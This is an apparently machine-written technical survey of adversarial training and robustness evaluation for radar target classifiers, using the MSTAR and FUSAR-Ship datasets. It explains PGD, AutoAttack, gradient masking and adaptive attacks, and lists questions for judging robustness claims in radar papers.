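# Adversarial training of radar target classifiers: SAR images and range profiles

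## Radar signatures, the MSTAR benchmark and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each input in whatever way most raises the network's error, and the network learns from the altered input under its correct label. Researchers developed the method on photographs and have since applied it to radar automatic target recognition (ATR), the task of identifying a vehicle, ship or aircraft from its radar echo.

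Radar suits target recognition because it works at night, through cloud and at long range, and deep networks now identify the vehicles in the standard test images almost without error. But the same networks fail when someone makes a small, carefully computed change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, claim that radar classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than optical ones because radar images are noisy and low in contrast, but they do not measure this. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021) attributes the problem mainly to overfitting, because a network that fits its training set too closely generalises badly and reacts more strongly to small changes.

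### From echoes to range profiles and images

A radar transmits a pulse and records the echoes. Echoes from farther surfaces arrive later, so delay measures distance. To separate surfaces that are close together, the radar sweeps the pulse across a band of frequencies and compares the recording with a copy of the transmitted pulse at every delay, which is called matched filtering. The output is a range profile, which gives echo strength at each distance along the radar's line of sight. A profile fine enough to separate the parts of a single target is called a high-resolution range profile (HRRP).

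A radar with more bandwidth can separate objects that are closer together, as *Denoising Convolution Algorithms and Applications to SAR Signal Processing* (2023) explains. The smallest separable distance is usually given as c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. Most research in this field uses MSTAR, a public US dataset of vehicle images. *Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022) reports that the MSTAR radar has a bandwidth of 0.591 GHz around a centre frequency of 9.60 GHz, for which the formula gives 0.25 m. The stated resolution is 0.3047 m, about one foot. The difference is roughly what one would expect from the smoothing window that radar processors apply, which suppresses false side echoes but loses some sharpness.

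A single range profile cannot separate two reflectors at the same distance, however far apart they are across the line of sight, because both fall into the same cell. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) recovers position across the line of sight by moving the antenna. The radar records a range profile at each point along the antenna's path, and the processor then combines the profiles coherently, using their phases as well as their strengths. *Indoor Synthetic Aperture Radar Measurements of Point-Like Targets* (2024) describes the procedure in these two stages.

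One common way to combine the profiles is backprojection, an algorithm described in *An Overview of Advances in Signal Processing Techniques* (2022). For each image pixel, the processor computes the round-trip distance from that spot to each antenna position. It takes the matching sample from each profile, reverses the phase rotation that this distance would have caused, and adds the samples. Echoes from that spot add in phase, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. A longer antenna path gives finer detail sideways. At 9.60 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.1 cm, one-foot detail requires the radar to observe the target over an arc of about 3°.

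Each pixel of the resulting image is a complex number, with a magnitude and a phase. MSTAR's files contain both, but the classifiers usually receive only the magnitude.

If the image contains so much more, why does anyone still classify range profiles? Long-range surveillance radars scan quickly over large areas, and processing a detailed two-dimensional map of every target costs too much time. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, treat the profile as a compression of such a map. For each range cell $r_i$ it adds up the echo strength σ over all the directions $\theta_j$ in the beam:

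$$\mathrm{HRRP}(r_i)=\sum_{\theta_j}\sigma(r_i,\theta_j)$$

The sum discards the sideways layout of the target, so two different targets can produce nearly the same profile from some viewing directions.

### Aspect angle and speckle

At these frequencies a vehicle behaves less like a painted surface than like a collection of bright points: corners, edges, flat plates. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, accordingly write the whole echo as a sum over such scattering centres. Without the factors that their formula adds for a reflector's length, orientation and frequency dependence, it reads

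$$E(f,\varphi)=\sum_i A_i\,\exp\!\left[-j\,\frac{4\pi f}{c}\,(x_i\cos\varphi+y_i\sin\varphi)\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the strength of reflector i, $(x_i, y_i)$ its position on the target, f the frequency and φ the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar views the target relative to the target's own axis.

Turning the target changes nearly everything in this sum. The strengths change because a flat plate returns a bright flash only when it faces the radar, and because some parts of the vehicle hide others. The distances also change. A reflector 3 m off to the side moves about 5 cm nearer or farther for each degree of turn, and crosses into the next one-foot cell after roughly 6°. The phases change much faster, because a 5 cm shift changes the round trip by 10 cm, more than three wavelengths at 9.60 GHz. Two reflectors that share a range cell but lie 3 m apart sideways therefore go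 from reinforcing each other to cancelling and back about three times within one degree.

A SAR image is less sensitive to aspect angle than a range profile because it also separates reflectors sideways. The relative phase of two reflectors inside the same one-foot image cell can change by only about a third of a cycle per degree. This is one reason to expect aspect angle to matter more for classifying profiles than images. When Brient and colleagues gave their networks the angle as an extra input, accuracy rose by about 7% on average. On profiles they computed from MSTAR images, a residual network's accuracy rose from 89.5% to 95.2%.

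The MSTAR figure needs some caution because all those profiles come from one depression angle (the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down), and the split between training and test sets kept only the class proportions equal. A test profile may therefore closely resemble a training profile taken a degree or so away, and knowing the angle makes the two easier to match. Brient and colleagues raise a related concern about one of their two ship datasets, where the angle patterns differ from ship to ship and may themselves identify a ship.

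Interference also produces speckle, the grainy variation in a SAR image that comes from many scatterers within one resolution cell. In a field of grass, a one-foot cell holds many blades and clods, each returning a weak echo with an effectively random phase. The echoes may add up in one cell and nearly cancel in the next, though the ground is the same, so a uniform field appears as a mottled pattern of bright and dark pixels.

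Speckle is often called noise, but unlike receiver noise, it is part of the radar echo. A second pass over unchanged ground with exactly the same geometry would record the same pattern, while a pass from another angle would record a different one. Speckle fluctuations also grow with the brightness of the surface. A radar classifier must tolerate large pixel-to-pixel differences that carry little information about the vehicle, but this tolerance does not necessarily protect it against a much smaller deliberate change.

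### The MSTAR images

MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. According to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, the public images come from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both used a Sandia National Laboratories sensor in the X band (frequencies around 10 GHz).

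The dataset consists mainly of chips, small images cut out around one target. In a working system, according to Wise and colleagues, one program searches a scene that may cover a square kilometre or more and cuts out whatever resembles a target, and a second program classifies each chip. Work on MSTAR classifiers concerns only the second program, with the vehicle already in the middle of the chip.

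The standard test has ten vehicle classes. Networks train on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on chips taken at 15°. The counts below follow the tables of Wise and colleagues, with one physical vehicle per class.

| Vehicle | Kind | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 233 | 195 |
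| BRDM2 | armoured scout car | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | armoured personnel carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | tank | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | tank | 232 | 196 |
| ZIL131 | truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23-4 | anti-aircraft gun | 299 | 274 |
| **Total** | | **2,747** | **2,425** |

The chips show each vehicle from all sides, at intervals of about one degree. The test is fairly easy. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) points out that its chips show the same individual vehicles as the training chips, down to the serial number. The depression angle changes by two degrees, enough to lengthen a vehicle's shadow on the ground by about 14%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, reports 99.1% accuracy for a modern network, which takes some of its cues from the ground around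 the vehicles.

Many papers give larger totals of 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains that the BMP2 and the T72 each exist in three variants. The four extra vehicles add 924 training and 778 test chips, which accounts for the whole difference. Shaya uses the larger version, while Wickramasinghe and colleagues use the smaller one.

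There are also smaller discrepancies. *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) lists 196 test chips for the BMP2 instead of 195, which would fit a different serial number of the same type. *Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* describes the reverse split, with training at 15°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the harder tests, which vary the depression angle, the vehicle's configuration or the amount of obstruction. Two MSTAR accuracies that differ by about a point may well come from different tests.

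The second dataset that recurs in this work is FUSAR-Ship. To build it, Hou, Ao and colleagues (*FUSAR-Ship*, 2020) took more than 5,000 ship chips from 126 scenes of the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3 and matched them with the identification messages that ships broadcast. Its pixels measure about 1.7 by 1.1 m (Fudan University, *FUSAR-Ship Dataset version 1.0*, 2020), so a ship shows far less fine structure than an MSTAR vehicle. The dataset's classes also differ greatly in size.

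### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within a fixed limit, to make a classifier fail. Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with weights θ, x for a chip, y for its true class, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true class. In the notation of Wickramasinghe and colleagues, the worst altered chip is

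$$\tilde{x}=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L(f_\theta(x'),y),\qquad B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The set B contains every image close enough to x to be permitted, and ε is the perturbation budget. The most common measure of closeness is the maximum norm, which allows each pixel's value to change by at most ε, independently of the others. Wickramasinghe and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and set ε = 8/255, about 0.031.

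*Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* also describes a formulation that drops the limit on the size of the change and looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Robustness is then measured as the average distance to the decision boundary. With a fixed limit, it is measured as accuracy, the share of test chips still classified correctly under attack. Accuracy is easier to compute and compare, but it depends on the limit and on the strength of the attack.

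The figure 8/255 comes from photographs, where 255 is the top brightness level of an 8-bit pixel. Radar echoes have no natural scale, so the physical size of an ε-change depends on how the chip was converted to numbers between 0 and 1. Two experiments with the same ε can therefore allow quite different attacks. If the values are plain magnitudes and the brightest reflector has the value 1, a change of 8/255, or 0.031, is 3% of the strongest echo, but it can double or wipe out the echo from a patch of grass 30 decibels weaker. If the values are logarithms of magnitude, stretched over 60 decibels, the same change alters every pixel, bright or dark, by about 1.9 decibels, or 24% in magnitude.

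How does an attacker find the worst change? The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

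The gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\tilde{x}^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big[\tilde{x}^{(t)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any image outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm, the projection clips each pixel to its permitted range. A pixel with the value 0.200 and a budget of 8/255 may range from 0.169 to 0.231. With steps of 2/255, four steps in the same direction bring it to the limit, and the projection undoes a fifth step. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves back. Wickramasinghe and colleagues start from the clean chip, but many other implementations start from a random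 point within the budget, which makes the search less likely to stall at the start.

PGD only approximates the maximum in the definition. Even if a chip is still classified correctly after the attack, the search may have missed a nearby perturbation that causes an error, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. PGD also assumes full access to the classifier (a white-box attack). Other attackers use the gradients of a substitute model or tailor the search to a particular defence.

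### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Its standard form, which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\;\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the change to each chip that most increases the loss under the current weights. The designer then chooses weights that minimize the average loss over the training data D with these changes applied, which is the outer minimization.

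In each training step with the settings of Wickramasinghe and colleagues, the program draws a batch of labelled chips, freezes the weights and runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each chip. Ten steps could change a pixel by 20/255, two and a half times the budget, so the attack can reach the limit and keep searching along it. The program then feeds the altered chips to the network, computes the loss against the true labels, and takes the gradient with respect to the weights. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then discards the altered chips and draws the next batch.

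Discarding the altered chips after each update matters because they were the worst case for weights that the update has since changed. A designer who instead generated one batch of adversarial chips in advance and mixed it into the training set would train the network to resist an attack on an earlier version of itself. Generating new attacks for each update requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, which makes training about eleven times as much work as ordinary training.

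When updating the weights, the program treats the altered chip as a constant, even though changing the weights would also change the worst attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the inner search has found the true maximum. PGD only approximates this maximum, and if the search is weak, the network trains against milder attacks than those that may later be used against it.

In some radar papers, "adversarial learning" refers instead to generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates artificial data and a second tries to tell them from real data. Lang, Fu and colleagues (2020) list these networks among the field's methods in *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing*.

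### Noise and attack in a linear classifier

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows why the tolerance of speckle and other noise gives so little protection. Let it compute a single score from a chip,

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i+b$$

and choose one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. An MSTAR chip of 128 × 128 pixels has n = 16,384. Let the weights $w_i$ have an average absolute size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255.

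An attacker who wants to raise the score adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ in the same direction, and the total shift is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\frac{8}{255}\times 16{,}384\times 0.01\approx 5.1$$

Now let each pixel change by the same amount but with a random sign. Half the contributions push the score up and half push it down, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains is the standard deviation of the sum. If all the weights have the same absolute size, that is

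$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{16{,}384}\approx 0.04$$

The two changes have the same size at every pixel, but one moves the score 128 times as far as the other. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels. It shrinks a little if the weights vary in size, to about 102 when they follow a bell curve. It doesn't depend on ε or on the overall size of the weights.

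If the score is read as the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, a chip with a score of 5.0 has a 99.3% probability of belonging to the first class. Random changes shift that probability by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The attack, applied in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it to −0.1, which switches the classification to the second class. For changes with random signs to have a typical effect as large as the attack's, each pixel would have to change by about 4, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

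The same arithmetic shows what adversarial training changes. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single FGSM step finds the exact worst case and the inner maximum has a formula. With the label y written as +1 or −1, and a loss ℓ that falls as y·s(x) grows, the worst-case loss is

$$\ell\Big(y\,s(x)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

Training on this loss subtracts 5.1 from the margin of every chip, and the classifier can reduce that shift only by reducing the sum of its absolute weights, here 164. Lowering the worst-case shift to 1 would require cutting the sum to about 32. The classifier would then have to rely on fewer, stronger cues instead of many faint ones spread over thousands of pixels. Some of those faint cues were probably useful on clean images, which is one possible explanation for why robustness can reduce accuracy. Training on random noise of the same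 size barely changes the weights, because the noise shifts the score by only 0.04 and so hardly affects the loss.

Deep networks are not linear, but within a region as small as ε they often behave nearly linearly, with the gradient acting as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as the main explanation of why adversarial examples exist. As this explanation would suggest, *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* reports that most SAR networks fail under random noise only when its variance is very large, while an adversarial example exists close to any input. Speckle differs somewhat from this random noise, since its swings are much larger than 0.031 on bright surfaces and vary in size between pixels. But speckle does not depend on the classifier's weights, so most of its effect on the score should average out in the same way.

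The gap between worst-case and random perturbations also depends on the number of inputs. Brient and colleagues reduce each MSTAR chip to a range profile of 128 cells, and with 128 inputs a worst-case perturbation has about 11 times the effect of one with random signs. A profile classifier can still be fragile, because each weight tends to be larger when there are fewer inputs, but random-noise tests should underestimate the worst case by less for a profile than for an image.

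## How a defence is tested, and how a test can mislead

A robust accuracy of 80% depends on the attack as much as on the classifier, because a weak attack leaves almost any classifier with a high score. To prove that a defence works, its designer would have to show that no permitted change to the input defeats it, and nobody can try every change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore advise designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defence. Tests range from random noise to attacks designed for a particular system.

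### Random noise, one-step attacks and transferred examples

The weakest test adds random noise within the budget ε. A network may pass thousands of these trials even when a nearby change would make it fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A high score shows that the classifier tolerates random noise, but is almost no evidence that it resists deliberate attack. Random noise is more useful for checking other attacks, because if it finds errors that a gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

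The one-step attack, FGSM, follows the gradient once. Passing this test shows only that one particular point on the edge of the permitted set causes no error. The test is especially misleading for networks trained on one-step attacks, because such training can distort the gradient near the training images without making the network robust. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that one-step training can fail abruptly, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and AutoAttack, a much stronger test described below. At three of four perturbation sizes, a network with one-step training scored within about a point of one with ten-step PGD training. At the fourth, the ten-step network scored 4.1% and the one-step network scored zero.

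In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the altered images on a substitute model and then feeds them to the defended one. A high score shows that the two models have different weak points. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that even networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if they start training from different random weights. They add that the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually cannot disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Transferred attacks do not need the defended model's gradients, though, so they can expose a defence that merely spoils those gradients.

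### Multi-step attacks and AutoAttack

A multi-step white-box attack such as PGD searches directly on the defended model, so high accuracy under it is stronger evidence of robustness, provided that the search has finished. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on photographs with a budget of 8/255 generally need 100 to 1,000 steps. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether accuracy falls further. They also recommend restarts, which repeat the search from different random points within the budget. An image counts as robust only if every run fails.

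More steps don't help if the attack climbs the wrong function. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score for class i and $p_i$ for the resulting probability, and let $t_i$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient that the attack follows is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_i (p_i-t_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

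When $p_y$ is almost 1, every coefficient is almost zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any classification. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published defence whose gradient had vanished at nearly every pixel. When they divided its scores by a constant, PGD, which had been ineffective, began to find errors.

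Their remedy is a loss that compares differences between scores, so that any common factor cancels:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here m is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. They also built a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and, when progress stalls, halves them and resumes from the best point so far.

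AutoAttack, the test that came out of this work, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- the self-adjusting PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search on the score-ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, which in a ten-class problem such as the standard MSTAR test covers all of them;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

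An image counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under each of the four attacks. Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show why one attack is not enough. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of about 8/255 for the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues and for three defences by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their colleagues.

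| Defence | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Designers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On Madry's network the gradient attacks nearly agree. On Pang's, the choice of loss decides whether accuracy appears to be 89.5% or zero.

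A high AutoAttack score rules out many common failures, including a poor step size and a saturated loss. But AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimal test. For example, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack by hand for Xiao's defence, and it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack. The two tests may have used different trained copies, since the claimed accuracies were 50.0% and 52.4%, but that would hardly explain the gap.

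### Gradient masking

Xiao's defence is a case of gradient masking, in which the attack's gradients carry no useful information although damaging inputs still exist. Tramèr and colleagues give a simpler case, a network that rounds its output scores to a very fine grid. Its classifications hardly change, but its scores now change in small steps and are constant between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. An attacker can still measure the slope by comparing the scores at two points a small distance apart.

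Xiao's network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, making the loss jump, so each gradient is valid only within a small region around the image. The attack that broke the defence averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which revealed the loss's overall trend despite the jumps.

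*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists warning signs that a reader can often check from a paper's results. For example, if a one-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step attack, the multi-step attack has probably got stuck, because it can make every change the one-step attack can, and others.

Black-box attacks, which do not use the defended model's gradients, should do no better than white-box attacks. Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, failed this check in its designers' own tests. Its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

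Accuracy that barely falls as ε grows is just as suspicious, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allowed. At ε = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every chip into the same uniform grey image, which a deterministic classifier must always put in the same class. The largest classes in the standard ten-vehicle MSTAR test set hold 274 of 2,425 chips, so accuracy under this attack can be at most 11%. A paper that reports higher accuracy at ε = 0.5 used a faulty attack.

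A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating a clean result on such checks as proof that gradients are not masked. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree, which a list of yes-or-no signs cannot measure.

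### Adaptive attacks on the whole system

An adaptive attack takes the defence's workings into account, and the need for one is clearest when the defence changes the input before classifying it. Suppose that a system resizes each image at random. Every classification then uses a slightly different function, and a gradient from one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker needs a change that works on average. If $f_{r_k}$ is the classifier under random draw $r_k$, the attacker can find such a change by averaging the gradients from n draws at each step:

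$$\bar{g}=\frac{\nabla_x L(f_{r_1}(x),y)+\dots+\nabla_x L(f_{r_n}(x),y)}{n}$$

Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing and padding photographs as a defence. They considered it computationally impossible to attack many of the random choices at once. The strongest attack they tried left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to zero by averaging the gradients over many random choices.

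Preprocessing causes a different difficulty. A filter g that cleans the image may contain steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding or compression. But a filter that removes only small disturbances returns nearly the image it received, so the attacker can run the real filter forwards and treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

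The gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to a misclassification. An attack that ignored the filter might produce changes that the filter then removes, which would make the defence look much stronger than it is.

Testing ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, requires both corrections. When Tramèr and colleagues approximated the reconstruction but ignored the randomness, an adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy under attack. Averaging over 40 random deletions lowered this to 32%. The same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so the preprocessing made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst cases.

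The attack must also optimise the right objective. One defence gave each class its own detector to reject suspicious images, and only the detector for the predicted class decided whether an image passed. The designers' adaptive attack instead raised the scores of the wrong-class detectors in general. Tramèr and colleagues used the whole budget to attack one class and its detector at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

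Surviving a well-designed adaptive attack is the best experimental evidence of robustness. That evidence still depends on the attacker's skill, and only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover only the specific images examined, and that the best defences without proofs appeared far more robust than the provable ones available in 2019.

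### Published image defences, then and now

Most of these precautions come from two re-evaluations of image defences. In one of them, in 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The claims held for the other two, which used forms of adversarial training. Madry's version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

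By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the count is not a failure rate for the whole field. Carlini worked on both re-evaluations, but Croce and Hein used an automatic tool and found much the same problem. Of 49 models that give a fixed answer for each input, all but one scored lower than their designers had reported, 13 by more than 10 points.

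Adversarially trained image models have improved considerably under the same test. The best CIFAR-10 network in that 2020 comparison kept 59.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.3% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which has 93.6% clean accuracy. Its figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The average is 53.4% for 98 CIFAR-10 models and 46.7% at 4/255 for 30 models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the current record may be higher.

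AutoAttack is still the usual standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench also lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score, which allows for results from stronger attacks.

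These percentages are a poor guide to what to expect on radar images, because accuracy under attack depends heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein found networks that kept over 90% accuracy at ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the perturbation limit used for CIFAR-10. A high score on radar images is therefore not suspicious in itself.

### One defended model, two scores

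This example uses invented numbers to compare two linear classifiers like the one worked out earlier, with the same number of pixels, size of weights and budget. One is undefended, and the other has a defence that changed the signs of many weights but not their sizes, so the two models' weights have the same sign at 55% of the pixels.

An attacker with full access to either model can alter a chip to shift that model's score by 5.1. When the same chip is given to the other model, the changes to 55% of the pixels push the score in the intended direction and the changes to the remaining 45% push it in the opposite direction, so the score shifts by (0.55 − 0.45) × 5.1, or about 0.51.

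Let each model classify 1,000 test chips, 20 of them wrongly. Of the correct ones, 30 have scores within 0.51 of the decision boundary, 750 lie between 0.51 and 5.1 from it, and 200 lie farther away. The accuracies are then:

| Attack computed on | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 98% | 98% |
| undefended model | 20% | 95% |
| defended model | 95% | 20% |

The defended model is exactly as fragile as the undefended one, but a researcher who computes one set of adversarial chips on the undefended model and tests both models on it will report that the defence raised accuracy from 20% to 95%. The 95% reflects only how much the two models' weights differ. Real networks often share more weaknesses than these two, so transferred attacks may lower accuracy more in practice, but the comparison is still unfair because the attack was computed on only the undefended model.

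### Questions to ask of a radar paper

Carlini and colleagues call their own, much longer checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and a short list needs the same caution.

- On which model did the researchers compute the attack? A white-box score requires new examples for each defended model. Examples from the undefended baseline give only a transferred score.
- What is ε, and on what pixel scale? The paper should say how the researchers converted echoes to pixel values. A curve that follows accuracy down to chance as ε grows is more informative than a single value.
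- How many steps and restarts did the attack use? The steps must be long enough together to reach the limit, and doubling their number should barely change the result. If there were several attacks, a chip should count as correct only when it survives all of them.
- What did the attacker know about the defence? If the system filters, randomises or rejects inputs, the attack should take those steps into account.
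- Which test images did the researchers use, and how many? Some papers count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which raises the score. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a random sample of 1,000 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points, while 100 images give about 10. Neighbouring MSTAR chips show the same vehicle about a degree apart, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

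## Training MSTAR classifiers against pixel perturbations

Most adversarial training of SAR classifiers alters the pixels of the finished image, since that is what the classifier receives. One of the earliest experiments, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2018, altered the radar signal instead. The two approaches produce very different attacks, even with the same numerical budget ε.

### Changing the signal or changing the image

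Radar engineers call the raw data behind a SAR image its phase history. It holds one complex number for each frequency and each antenna position, and every pixel depends on all of them. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, attacked the phase history because they wanted to model changes in the signal that reaches the sensor. If s is the phase history and g is the processing that turns it into an image, their one-step attack is

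$$s'=s+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_s L(f_\theta(g(s)),y)\big)$$

The gradient passes back through the network and then through the image formation. The second step is easy to differentiate because backprojection only multiplies the samples by known phase factors and sums them.

A simplified case shows what this does to the budget. Suppose that there are N samples and N pixels, and that image formation is a Fourier transform, scaled so that a reflector of strength 1 contributes a value of size 1 to every sample and produces a pixel of size 1. If the attacker changes each sample by at most ε, the resulting changes in the complex pixels obey

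$$\sum_{m=1}^{N}|\Delta x_m|^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|\Delta s_n|^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

The attacker has a fixed amount of energy to distribute over the image. Putting it all in one place creates a false reflector of strength ε, while spreading it evenly changes each of the N pixels by ε/√N. Goodwin and colleagues used 64 frequencies. With 64 antenna positions as well, N would be 4,096 and each pixel would change by ε/64. A pixel attack with the same ε can change all 4,096 pixels by ε, which takes 4,096 times as much energy.

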